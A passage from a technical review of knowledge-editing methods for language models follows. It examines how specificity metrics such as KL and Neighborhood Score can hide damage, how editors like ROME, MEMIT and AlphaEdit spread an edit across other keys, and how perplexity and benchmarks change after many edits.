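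To save computation, EVK-Align calculates KL only over the tokens that the original model found most probable (the top 10 early in the search and the top 50 later), after rescaling both models' probabilities on those tokens to add up to 1. This can hide bleed-over. If only the top two tokens are used in the Musée d'Orsay example, Paris and Lyon have rescaled probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 before the edit and 0.75 and 0.25 after it. The KL falls from 0.24 to 0.02 because the calculation leaves out Rome. A new object that starts outside the original model's top 50 could become much more probable on a noisy prompt while barely changing the KL.

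### Do the noisy points correspond to anything?

Liu, Chen and colleagues test the model on noisy embeddings, which users cannot type as prompts. They acknowledge that these points need not match any text, so they measure stability instead of correctness. Damage at such a point harms no one if no prompt ever puts the model in that state.

The size of the noise makes the worry more serious. An embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves it by about $0.3 \times \sqrt{4096}$, or 19 units, in a random direction. Real tokens are isolated points, so the result is very unlikely to match one. Editing research also uses Gaussian noise to make a model lose a fact on purpose. To find the layers that store the fact, researchers add noise to the model's internal vectors until the fact is lost, then restore the vectors one at a time to see which ones bring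 it back.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also mapped the test points in two dimensions. The noisy points mostly fell in different areas from CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, which the researchers interpret as broader coverage. But the map would show the same separation if the noisy points were in regions that no text occupies.

The best evidence for the method is that EVK-Align improved results on real neighborhood prompts even though it trains only on noisy points. The benefit depends on keeping those points close to real text. In tests on Llama 3, the Neighborhood Score was 80.3 with noise of 0.1, 78.3 with noise of 0.3 and 77.7 with noise of 0.5, and the last score is hardly better than AlphaEdit alone. Using ten noisy copies per edit instead of one made no clear difference. Some of the gain may come from a weaker edit, since generalization fell slightly.

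Very small noise creates a different problem, because a point close to "The Louvre is in" may be within the scope of the edit. The edited model should then answer "Rome", as it should for a paraphrase, but EVK-Bench would count that answer as instability. A noisy point has no meaning that a tester could use to decide whether it is in scope.

### Random text and concentrated damage

Random sentences avoid both problems, since they are real text and almost certainly outside the edit's scope. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, measured KL on such text for a different kind of edit, one that stops a model from reproducing a passage it has memorized. Their method finds neurons that push the model toward a word in the passage and changes the vectors those neurons add to the model's internal state. They edited OLMo-7B,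 a model with seven billion weights, separately for each of 634 passages it could reproduce, running the tests and restoring the weights each time.

They compared the next-token distributions at 20 positions in random sentences per edit. They also ran a targeted test, which they call same-target damage. For example, an edit might suppress the word "single" to stop a model from completing the first line of *Pride and Prejudice*. The test would then use other sentences where "single" comes next and the original model predicts it correctly, and count how often the edited model gets it wrong. The table includes REVS, an earlier method for the same task.

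| Method | KL on random text | Same-target damage |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 0.0004 | 19.3% |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 0.0023 | 53.3% |
| REVS | 0.0001 | 4.1% |

With up to 20 updates, the model lost more than half of its previously correct predictions of the suppressed words, but KL on random text was only about 0.002 because few random positions call for one of those words. The 0.0004 in the first row is an average over 12,680 positions. It would be the same if 13 positions had each shifted by 0.43, MEMIT's average on neighborhood prompts in the preservation-weight test, and the rest had not shifted at all.

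The two tests can rank methods in opposite orders. Hakimi and colleagues tried a variant that promotes the end-of-text marker instead of suppressing the memorized word. It had a higher KL on random text than suppression with up to five updates (0.0030 against 0.0004), but it caused less same-target damage (8.8% against 19.3%).

A high KL on random text is still informative. On Llama 2, REVS had a KL of 1.06, and accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 5.4 points. The study didn't edit facts or measure KL on neighborhood prompts, so it can't show how KL on random text compares with KL on neighborhood prompts after the same factual edit. It shows that an edit can have a low KL on random text and still do considerable damage close to the edit.

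### Why KL figures from different papers don't match

After MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, Liu, Xu and colleagues report an average KL of 0.81 on Multi-CounterFact's test prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report 0.00000029 for the same model and editor on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, which is almost three million times smaller. Several differences in method can separate KL figures:

- **Direction.** The order of the two models makes a large difference when the new object was very improbable before the edit. If Rome rises from 0.001 to 0.301 and the other words shrink in proportion, KL is 0.35 with the original model first and 1.47 with the edited model first. All four studies in this section put the original first, so direction doesn't explain the gap between them.
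- **Token position.** Both groups that tested factual edits read the distribution at the end of a prompt that calls for a particular fact. Hakimi and colleagues read it at random points in sentences, where grammar often settles the next word and an edit to a fact has little effect.
- **Number of edits.** Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured KL after one edit, while Liu, Xu and colleagues measured it after 2,000.
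- **Averaging.** Papers can average over prompts, over edits or over the tokens of the vocabulary, and the last of these makes the figure tens of thousands of times smaller.

The KL figures that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues published can't be averages of the formula they print, because their own Neighborhood Magnitudes imply much larger values. On CounterFact+, where the edit statement precedes the prompt, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the correct object a probability 0.08 higher than the false one, on average. After a ROME edit, it was 0.38 lower. This change of 0.46 means that, on average, at least 0.23 of the probability moved from some words to others. By Pinsker's inequality, if a share $T$ of the probability moves, KL is at least $2T^2$, which is about 0.1 here. The published figure is 0.000033. Averaging over the vocabulary probably explains most of the gap.

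Dividing by the vocabulary size would produce figures this small, and the KL function in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use for such models, does this by default. Multiplying the published figures by GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives the values in the table. This correction is an inference from the numbers, but it puts the figures in the same range as those in the later work.

| Editor (GPT-2 XL, one edit) | Neighborhood prompts, published | Rescaled | With the edit statement in front, published | Rescaled |
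|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT+L | 0.0000072 | 0.36 | 0.0000095 | 0.48 |
| ROME | 0.0000015 | 0.08 | 0.000033 | 1.66 |
| MEMIT | 0.00000029 | 0.01 | 0.0000090 | 0.45 |

The division doesn't affect comparisons within one model. Mentioning the edit in the prompt multiplies KL by 31 for MEMIT and 22 for ROME, but only by 1.3 for FT+L, whose KL is already high without it. On CounterFact+, FT+L has a better Neighborhood Score than MEMIT (0.38 against 0.32), but their KL is about the same, with MEMIT slightly better. MEMIT's corrected KL on neighborhood prompts is about 0.015 after one edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues found 0.81 after 2,000 edits, roughly 55 times as much.

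## Experiments that vary what the edit protects

How much an edit disturbs unrelated prompts depends on what the editing method protects while it computes the edit. Liu and colleagues varied how heavily MEMIT protects its sample of other facts, and other researchers have varied what the sample contains. Changing a weight matrix for one input always changes its output for some others, and the protected sample largely determines which ones.

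### How a feed-forward layer stores facts by key

A feed-forward layer first uses a matrix and a nonlinear function to turn each token's internal vector into a longer vector, the key. It then multiplies the key by a second matrix, $W$, to get the value, which it adds to the token's vector. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a lookup table that maps a key, which identifies a subject, to a value, which contains the information the layer adds about that subject. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys of many subjects and the columns of $V$ are their values, then $W$ approximately solves $WK = V$. This is a hypothesis about how the layer works, and ROME is partly a test of it.

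A matrix is a restricted kind of lookup table because it is linear, meaning that $W(k_1 + k_2) = Wk_1 + Wk_2$. If the Louvre's key is the sum of two other subjects' keys, its value is the sum of their values. Changing the Louvre's value therefore changes at least one of the other two values, and their changes add up to the Louvre's. An editor can only control how the change is divided between them.

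### The share of an edit that reaches another key

ROME makes the key of the edited subject, $k_*$, return a new value, $v_*$, while disturbing a sample of other keys as little as possible. With the sample's keys as the columns of $K$, it solves

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Provided that $W$ was already the best fit to the sample, the solution is

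$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change that the edit needs at the edited key, and $C$ records how strongly the sample's keys use each direction. To see what happens to any other key $k$, multiply the weight change by $k$:

$$(\hat{W} - W)\,k = (v_* - Wk_*) \cdot \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

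The fraction on the right is a number, the share of the edit that reaches $k$. Meng and colleagues don't state it, but it follows from their formula. If the edit moves the Louvre's value toward Rome, it moves every other subject's value in the same direction, scaled by that subject's share. A share of 0 leaves a subject's value unchanged, and a share of 1 gives it the whole change. The share can also be negative or greater than 1.

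Suppose a toy layer has keys made of two numbers, and the edited key is $k_* = (1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the sample uses both directions equally. The denominator is 2, and the numerator is 1 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so each of these keys receives 50% of the change.

If the sample has ten keys, nine equal to $(1,0)$ and one equal to $(0,1)$, then $C = \text{diag}(9,1)$, $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9,\,1)$, and the denominator is $10/9$. The key $(1,0)$ receives $(1/9)/(10/9)$, or 10% of the change, and $(0,1)$ receives $1/(10/9)$, or 90%.

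The two shares add up to 100% in both cases because $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two keys. The edited fact is the same in both, so the sample alone determines which subject keeps most of its old value. ROME's split minimizes the total squared change over the sample. For the ten keys, that total is $9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.9$, compared with $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$ for an even split. But most of the change falls on the rare key, so a subject with that key gets nearly the same edit as the Louvre.

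### What is in the Wikipedia sample

Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running randomly chosen articles from a May 2020 Wikipedia snapshot through the model. GPT-2 XL can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so the keys came from at least 98 articles, and probably a few hundred, of the about six million then in English Wikipedia.

The sample contains the key at every token, including words such as "the", not only names. ROME makes its edits at the last token of a subject's name, and only a small part of the sample comes from such positions. Most museums, actors and universities that a user might ask about don't appear in it.

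ROME's Neighborhood Score on GPT-2 XL nevertheless stayed within three points of the unedited model's. The sample can protect subjects it doesn't contain because $C$ describes directions, not individual subjects. If the keys for museums tend to use certain directions, a few museums in the sample will make the edit avoid those directions for other museums too. Subjects whose keys use directions that are rare in ordinary Wikipedia text get less protection, as the key $(0,1)$ does in the toy layer.

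### Fine-tuning has no sample, and MEND learns one

Plain fine-tuning fits the same scheme. Mitchell and colleagues use the fact that, for a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is a product of two vectors, $\delta u^{\top}$. The vector $u$ is the matrix's input, which for $W$ is the key. One step of fine-tuning therefore changes the value at another key $k$ by a share $(u^{\top}k)/(u^{\top}u)$ of the change at $u$. This is ROME's share with the identity matrix in place of $C$, so fine-tuning in effect protects every direction equally. The match is only approximate with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step.

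Real prompts have several tokens, and the gradient is a sum of one product per token. Some of these tokens are relation words, such as "is in the city of", so a fine-tuning step also changes what the layer returns for those words in prompts about other subjects. This may be why fine-tuned models give the new object for so many neighbors.

MEND replaces $\delta$ and $u$ with vectors $\tilde{\delta}$ and $\tilde{u}$ from its editor networks, so the share becomes $(\tilde{u}^{\top}k)/(\tilde{u}^{\top}u)$. The networks learn to choose these vectors before any real edit, in repeated training steps:

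1. Draw an edit, a rewording of its prompt and a locality input $x_{\text{loc}}$.
2. Apply the edit to the model.
3. Compute the loss, $-c\log P^*(y' \mid x') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, P^*(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$, where $x'$ is the rewording, $y'$ its new answer and $c$ a constant that sets the strength of the edit.
4. Adjust the editor networks to lower the loss.

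MEND draws the locality input independently of the edit, so the two are very likely unrelated. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the edit concerns the British prime minister, and the locality input is a question about which team Messi plays for. An editor can therefore get a low loss by making the model give the new object for every subject of the edited relation, as CounterFact-trained MEND apparently did.

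### Penalizing a change or ruling it out

ROME always installs the exact value it has chosen, whatever this costs the sample. MEMIT weighs the two against each other. In its formula, the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the subjects in a batch, the columns of $R$ are the changes planned for them, and $C$ is now the average of $kk^{\top}$ over Wikipedia keys. MEMIT looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

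$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^{\top})$$

The first term is small when the edits get the changes planned for them. The second is $\lambda$ times the average squared change over the sample, with $\lambda$ as the preservation weight. The minimum has a closed form:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(\lambda C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

*MetaKE* (March 2026) derives the effect of this on a single edit with key $k_1$. The output at $k_1$ changes by only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the planned amount, where $\rho = k_1^{\top}(\lambda C)^{-1}k_1$, and the change at any other key shrinks by the same factor. For a single edit, MEMIT therefore changes other keys' outputs in the same proportions as ROME, but by less.

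The fraction depends heavily on the subject. The 95th percentile of $\rho$ was 48.9 times the 5th across 500 zsRE requests, and four to five times the 5th on CounterFact. For keys of similar length, $\rho$ is low when the key lies in directions that the sample uses often. The subjects that most resemble the sample are therefore the best protected from other edits and also the hardest to edit.

AlphaEdit rules out some changes completely. It finds the directions that the sampled keys don't use, called their null space, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a key lying in those directions. For the sampled keys $K_0$, this gives $PK_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight change by $P$, so the change has no effect on the sampled keys. It then chooses the change that comes closest to the planned one while keeping two things small, the weight change itself and its effect on the keys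 of earlier edits, $K_p$. For a single edit with planned change $r$, the result is

$$\Delta = r\,k_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + k_1k_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

This works only if the sample leaves some directions free. A large sample rarely leaves any direction completely unused, so in practice AlphaEdit treats directions that the sample barely uses as free, which makes the protection approximate. The edited subject's key must also have a component in the free directions, because otherwise $Pk_1 = 0$ and the weight change is zero. Each edit also leaves less room for later edits, which have to avoid disturbing it.

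The table shows the results of applying the four approaches to the toy layer. The edited key is $(1,1)$, and the sample contains nine copies of the key $(1,0)$ and one of $(0,1)$. Each entry is a percentage of the planned change.

| Editor | At the edited key (1,1) | At (1,0) | At (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning step, scaled to install the full change | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| ROME | 100% | 10% | 90% |
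| MEMIT, with $\lambda$ set to let 90% through | 90% | 9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, counting the second direction as unused | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The AlphaEdit row ignores the method's penalty on the size of the weight change. AlphaEdit protects the common key perfectly but applies the whole edit to the rare one. Counting a direction as unused when one key in ten lies along it is a poor approximation, and real editors use a much stricter limit. But any subject whose key lies mostly in the directions counted as unused is exposed to the edit in the same way as $(0,1)$, and the sample does not show this.

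### Adding unedited facts to fine-tuning

A simpler way to protect other facts is to train on them during the edit. Mitchell and colleagues found that continuing to train on the original data while fine-tuning on an edit preserved other outputs better, but the new fact still didn't carry over to rewordings. This method also requires the full training set at every edit.

Gangadhar and Stratos used far fewer facts. For each of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, they added 15 paraphrases and 20 random facts from the part of the dataset they weren't testing on, which made 360,000 training sentences. They filtered out any fact that appeared in the evaluation and trained only on the object of each sentence.

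| GPT-J trained on | Generalization | Neighborhood Score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited) | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Edits | 62.1 | 34.7 | 563.6 |
| Edits and paraphrases | 92.5 | 38.0 | 550.7 |
| Edits, paraphrases and random facts | 93.6 | 72.0 | 352.0 |

The random facts raised the Neighborhood Score by 34 points without lowering generalization. When Gangadhar and Stratos repeated the experiment on only three of the model's layers, the score rose from 54.2 to 80.2, close to the unedited model's score. Because the other training settings stayed the same, these comparisons are good evidence that the added facts caused the improvement.

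The random facts may not have worked by preserving what the model knew. One of the two printed examples places Haines Borough, which is in Alaska, in Nevada. CounterFact's training records contain false objects, so some of the "unedited" facts may themselves be edits. If so, part of the gain may come from teaching the model that different subjects have different answers, so that it can't lower its training loss by giving the same new object for every subject of a relation.

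The random facts protected the model's answers to factual prompts but not its fluency, which measures how varied its text is and falls when it repeats itself. With the random facts, fluency dropped from 550.7 to 352.0. The training sentences are all short statements of fact in which the model has to predict only the object, so they do not train it to keep writing normal paragraphs. Gangadhar and Stratos then added ordinary Wikipedia text to the training, with a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for the facts. Fluency rose to 609.2, and a combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity fell only from 86.5 to 84.8.

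For single edits to GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos found similar facts more helpful than random ones. They picked the 15 facts closest to each edit using Sentence-BERT, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. They suggest that the choice of examples matters more when fine-tuning on so little data. Coverage may also matter. The 200,000 random facts used with 10,000 edits are enough to include many of the subjects and most of the relations in the test prompts, while 15 random facts for a single edit will probably include nothing close to it.

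They also tried adding unedited facts to SWEA⊕OS, a method that acts only when it recognizes the edited subject's name. The Neighborhood Score hardly changed (79.0 before and 79.4 after). Gangadhar and Stratos conclude that a method that can identify the subject doesn't need this protection, and that identifying the subject perfectly would give optimal locality. This conclusion holds only for prompts about other subjects, because a method triggered by the name also acts on questions about the edited subject's other facts.

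### Protecting the other candidate answers

*KLOD* (August 2026) instead protects the rest of the model's output distribution on the edited prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the new object. Suppose the model completes the Louvre prompt with Paris at probability 0.80, France at 0.15 and Rome at 0.05, and the edit raises Rome to 0.85. The cross-entropy would be the same whether the remaining 0.15 went almost entirely to Paris or almost entirely to France.

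The KLOD method adds a KL term that covers every token except the new object, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, this term is zero if Paris and France keep their old ratio, at about 0.126 and 0.024. Another KL term keeps the model's predictions unchanged at earlier positions in the prompt, such as those in "The Louvre is in". Training stops raising the new object's probability once it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85.

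The experiment made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training one weight matrix on all of them together. Locality is the percentage of predictions on unrelated prompts that stayed the same. The table shows the results of removing each part of the method. Every version installed more than 99% of the edits.

| Version | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.4 | 44.8 |
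| Without the term for earlier positions | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| Same, with the new object included in the other KL term | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Without the term for the other candidate answers | 52.7 | 9.2 |
| Without either term | 61.7 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 55.8 | 1.9 |

Most of the protection on CounterFact comes from preserving the other candidate answers. Stopping at a threshold barely changes locality by itself (2.0 with it and 1.9 without it). Leaving the new object out of the KL term also matters, because a term that includes it works against the edit. On zsRE, the two preservation terms are about equally useful. Locality is 81.3 with only the term for the other answers, 82.1 with only the term for earlier positions, and 86.5 with both.

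The KLOD method improves locality even though its protected sample contains only the edited prompts and no facts about other subjects. This is probably because the edited prompts resemble the test prompts. An easy way to make Rome the answer is to make Paris and France less probable, but the same weight change would also make them less probable after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A change that keeps Paris and France in proportion is less likely to do this. The term helped most for edits whose new object was initially least probable. It added 45.7 points of locality for the quarter of CounterFact edits with the lowest initial probability, compared with 33.3 for the quarter with the highest. *KLOD* presents this as supporting evidence and makes no causal claim from it.

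The full method also generalizes less than ordinary cross-entropy, so part of its gain in locality could come from a weaker edit. With the threshold raised almost to 1, generalization reached 62.4, higher than with cross-entropy, but locality fell to 19.5. Less than half of the locality gain therefore remains when the edit is at least as strong, though 19.5 is still about ten times the 1.9 for cross-entropy. Even at the normal threshold, more than half of the predictions on unrelated prompts changed after 3,000 edits.

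### The "is a" prompt and a run without it

ROME protects one more input, which concerns the edited subject. While searching for the new value, it adds the term

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $p'$ has the form "The Louvre is a". This term penalizes a new value that would change how the model completes that sentence. Meng and colleagues call the problem it addresses essence drift, a change in what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.

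The term reduces essence drift but doesn't prevent it. After a ROME edit to make Microsoft the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a racing game, GPT-2 XL wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. In another sample, it still described the product as something a game studio would make. The larger GPT-J still described it as a game after the same edit.

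*MetaKE* measures how much this kind of prompt contributes. Most editing methods choose a target for the edited layer before computing the weight change, so the choice doesn't account for how much of the target that change will install. MetaKE simulates the weight change while it is still adjusting the target, and adds a KL term on "{subject} is a" to the loss in that simulation. In one experiment, the researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J without this term, with it, and with neighborhood prompts from records outside the test in its place.

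| Inputs protected in the simulation | Generalization | Neighborhood Score | Seconds per 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.82 | 75.97 | 459 |
| "{subject} is a" | 98.75 | 76.76 | 518 |
| One neighborhood prompt | 98.55 | 76.87 | 551 |
| Five neighborhood prompts | 98.35 | 77.21 | 773 |

The differences are in the expected order but small. Using five neighborhood prompts per edit raised the score by 1.24 points over no protection and took 68% more time. The unedited GPT-J scores about 83 on neighborhood prompts, so this gain recovers less than a fifth of what editing lost. The experiment used a single random seed, and the main MetaKE result on GPT-J varied by about 0.4 points across three seeds, so the gaps between adjacent rows may be chance.

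The run without the extra term still had protection, because all four runs kept AlphaEdit's projection, which protects the sampled facts, and started from a target that an earlier search had already constrained with its own KL term. The small effect shows only that the extra term adds little to these protections. The "is a" prompt may still be useful, especially since the Neighborhood Score tests only other subjects, while the prompt protects what the model says about the edited one.

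The best weight for the earlier KL term also differs between subjects. *MetaKE* splits requests into groups with high and low $\rho$ and tries seven weights, from 0.008 to 0.5. With MEMIT, edits in the high-$\rho$ group succeeded most often at a much smaller weight than edits in the low-$\rho$ group. Editors normally use one weight for every request, so the term is too strong for some edits and too weak for others. The experiment measured only whether the edits succeeded, so the effect of the weight on specificity is unknown.

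### Where the protection ends

Changing the protected sample or the protection term changes specificity even when the edits stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from Gangadhar and Stratos and the *KLOD* ablations, where the differences are far larger than chance could explain. However, their scores come from prompts about other subjects and models with at most eight billion parameters.

Protecting a sample of keys protects other keys only to the extent that they resemble the sample. Because the layer is linear, a weight change that preserves the outputs for the sampled keys also preserves the output for any linear combination of them. A key with a large component outside their span has no such protection. The loss of fluency after training on short facts is probably the same effect at the level of whole texts.

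In ROME's formula, the share for $k = k_*$ is 1 whatever $C$ is. The edited subject's other facts depend on nearly the same key, so no sample of other subjects can protect them.

The same formula creates a conflict between specificity and generalization. The key for the Louvre depends on the words before the name, so it differs between a short question and the middle of a long article. The edit should reach all of these keys and none of the keys of other museums. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Keys to Robust Edits* that the keys existing editors use cannot be both stable across contexts and precise enough to pick out a single subject.

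An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the Louvre's key be $(1,0)$ in a short prompt and $(0.6,0.8)$ in a long one, and let another museum's key be $(0.8,0.6)$. If an editor uses the short-prompt key and $C$ is the identity, the Louvre in the long prompt receives 60% of the change and the other museum receives 80%. The other museum's key equals 0.35 times the short-prompt key plus 0.75 times the long-prompt key, so if an editor gives both of the Louvre's keys the full change, the other museum must receive 110% of it. If the editor instead leaves the other museum unchanged and still gives the short prompt the full change, the Louvre in the long prompt receives −47%, which pushes it away from Rome.

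Real keys have thousands of numbers, so such exact mixtures are rare and an editor has more room to make changes. As a compromise, ROME averages the key over 20 random beginnings of five or ten tokens. When Meng and colleagues used no beginnings, the combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten beginnings of 50 tokens raised it only to 89.3. Yan and colleagues instead separate the editing key from the model's own representation and train a small module to adjust the key, so that it responds to the edited subject in different contexts but not to other subjects.

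## Whole-model tests after many edits

Editing methods that protect other facts reduce unwanted changes to them but rarely eliminate those changes. Keeping a model current would take hundreds or thousands of successive edits, and the remaining changes would accumulate. To measure their combined effect, researchers test the whole model on ordinary text, standard benchmarks and long passages.

### How small changes add up

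Suppose every edit passes on 1% of its change to the key of one unrelated subject. One such change is probably too small for any test to detect. After 1,000 edits of equal size, these changes add up to ten times a full edit if they all point the same way, but only about 0.3 times if their directions are unrelated, because they partly cancel.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, measured how much ROME's edits changed the weights of GPT-2 XL. The second column gives the sum of the absolute changes.

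| Edits | Total change in the weights | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 52.2% |

Fifteen edits moved the weights about seven times as far as one edit did. Changes in unrelated directions would have moved them about four times as far, and changes in the same direction fifteen times as far, so the edits seem to have partly reinforced each other. The comparison is rough because single edits differ in size.

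### Perplexity and what an average can hide

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the edited model's perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P^*(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/50 on average (a geometric mean). Lower perplexity is better.

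Measuring perplexity takes much less computation than running a set of benchmarks. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether perplexity could replace the benchmarks in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*. They edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities from normal up to about 50,000, and found that versions with higher perplexity generally scored lower on the benchmarks.

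Perplexity is an average, though, so it can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse on a few facts. If an edit cuts the probability of one correct word from 0.8 to 0.001, and that word appears once in a test text of 20,000 tokens, perplexity rises only from 50 to 50.02. Similarly, a benchmark score doesn't change if the edited model loses five correct answers and gains five others.

### Collapse after a single edit

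Gu and colleagues used four editors to change zsRE facts in GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-weight versions of LLaMA and Llama 2, then tested the models on eight tasks, including math problems, summarization and sentiment analysis. A single edit with KN, which changes the neurons it links to a fact, altered less than 1% of LLaMA's weights but brought its scores on all eight tasks close to zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted down as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, scores usually fell as the number of facts per batch grew.

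Gu and colleagues blamed the size of the weight changes. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the 40% of the changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. Models edited with RECT kept more than 94% of their edit success and generalization and did better on most general tasks than models edited without it. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and the researchers left longer sequences of edits to future work.

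Yang and colleagues looked for rare cases in which a single edit makes a model collapse. They applied each ROME edit from CounterFact to the original model and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. This happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2. The table shows the worst case for each model. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, so guessing scores 25%, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage.

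| Model | Perplexity, before → after | HellaSwag, before → after | LAMBADA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0.0% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 37 → 7,751 | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

The usual specificity test can miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited model had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it did little better than guessing on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Another edit changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto. The locality score after that edit was zero, but perplexity and PIQA accuracy were normal.

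Averages over many edits also hide these cases. CounterFact has 21,919 records, so if Yang and colleagues tried all of them, fewer than 1 in 250 edits caused a collapse in any of the models. At GPT-2 XL's rate, about 26 of the 7,500 edits in the 2022 comparison of editors would have caused a collapse. If each had lowered Neighborhood Score by 30 points, the average would have fallen by only 0.1 points. But in a long sequence, one such edit is enough to ruin the model. At GPT-J's rate, 500 randomly chosen edits would have about an 86% chance of including at least one.

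For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the edits that caused collapse mostly had subjects that were single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". For Llama 2, the subjects were usually names ending in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." To test the first pattern, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits about common one-word subjects. About a third of these (469) each collapsed GPT-2 XL when applied alone with ROME. They also found much larger weight changes in a collapsed Llama 2 than in a stable edited one, but did not explain why these subjects cause such large changes.

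### Sequences of about a hundred edits

Yang and colleagues then tested the 107 hard edits, those that had collapsed at least one model, along with 107 ordinary edits. They applied the edits in each set one after another. With most combinations of editor and model, the model collapsed within 60 hard edits. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after all 107 edits. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

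| Edits | Editor | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| Ordinary | ROME | 38 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary | MEMIT | 100 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary | FT+L | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | MEND | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard | ROME | 119 billion | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard | MEMIT | 68,500 | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

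After ordinary edits with MEMIT, the model lost nearly all of its correct answers on Natural Questions. Its perplexity was 100, far below the cutoff of 1,000, so the cutoff detects ruined models but not seriously damaged ones. Yang and colleagues concluded that both ROME and MEMIT preserve the model's abilities on ordinary edits, which is fair only for ROME.

### Thousands of edits to Llama 3

Later editors hold up over more edits. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) made up to 5,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Their editor, NMKE, starts from AlphaEdit's update but applies it only to selected neurons. It scores each neuron by how much amplifying its contribution raises the probability of the target answer, then keeps neurons that help across many prompts and neurons that help strongly on a single prompt. The table shows locality on zsRE, where 1 is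 the best possible score.

| Editor | 100 edits | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| NMKE | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

After 1,500 edits with AlphaEdit, the model solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of math word problems, or HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The model edited with NMKE kept much more of these abilities, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was still 59% after 5,000 edits. The exact number of edits at which the AlphaEdit model failed is uncertain, because a second table in the paper lists the same scores for 2,000 edits.

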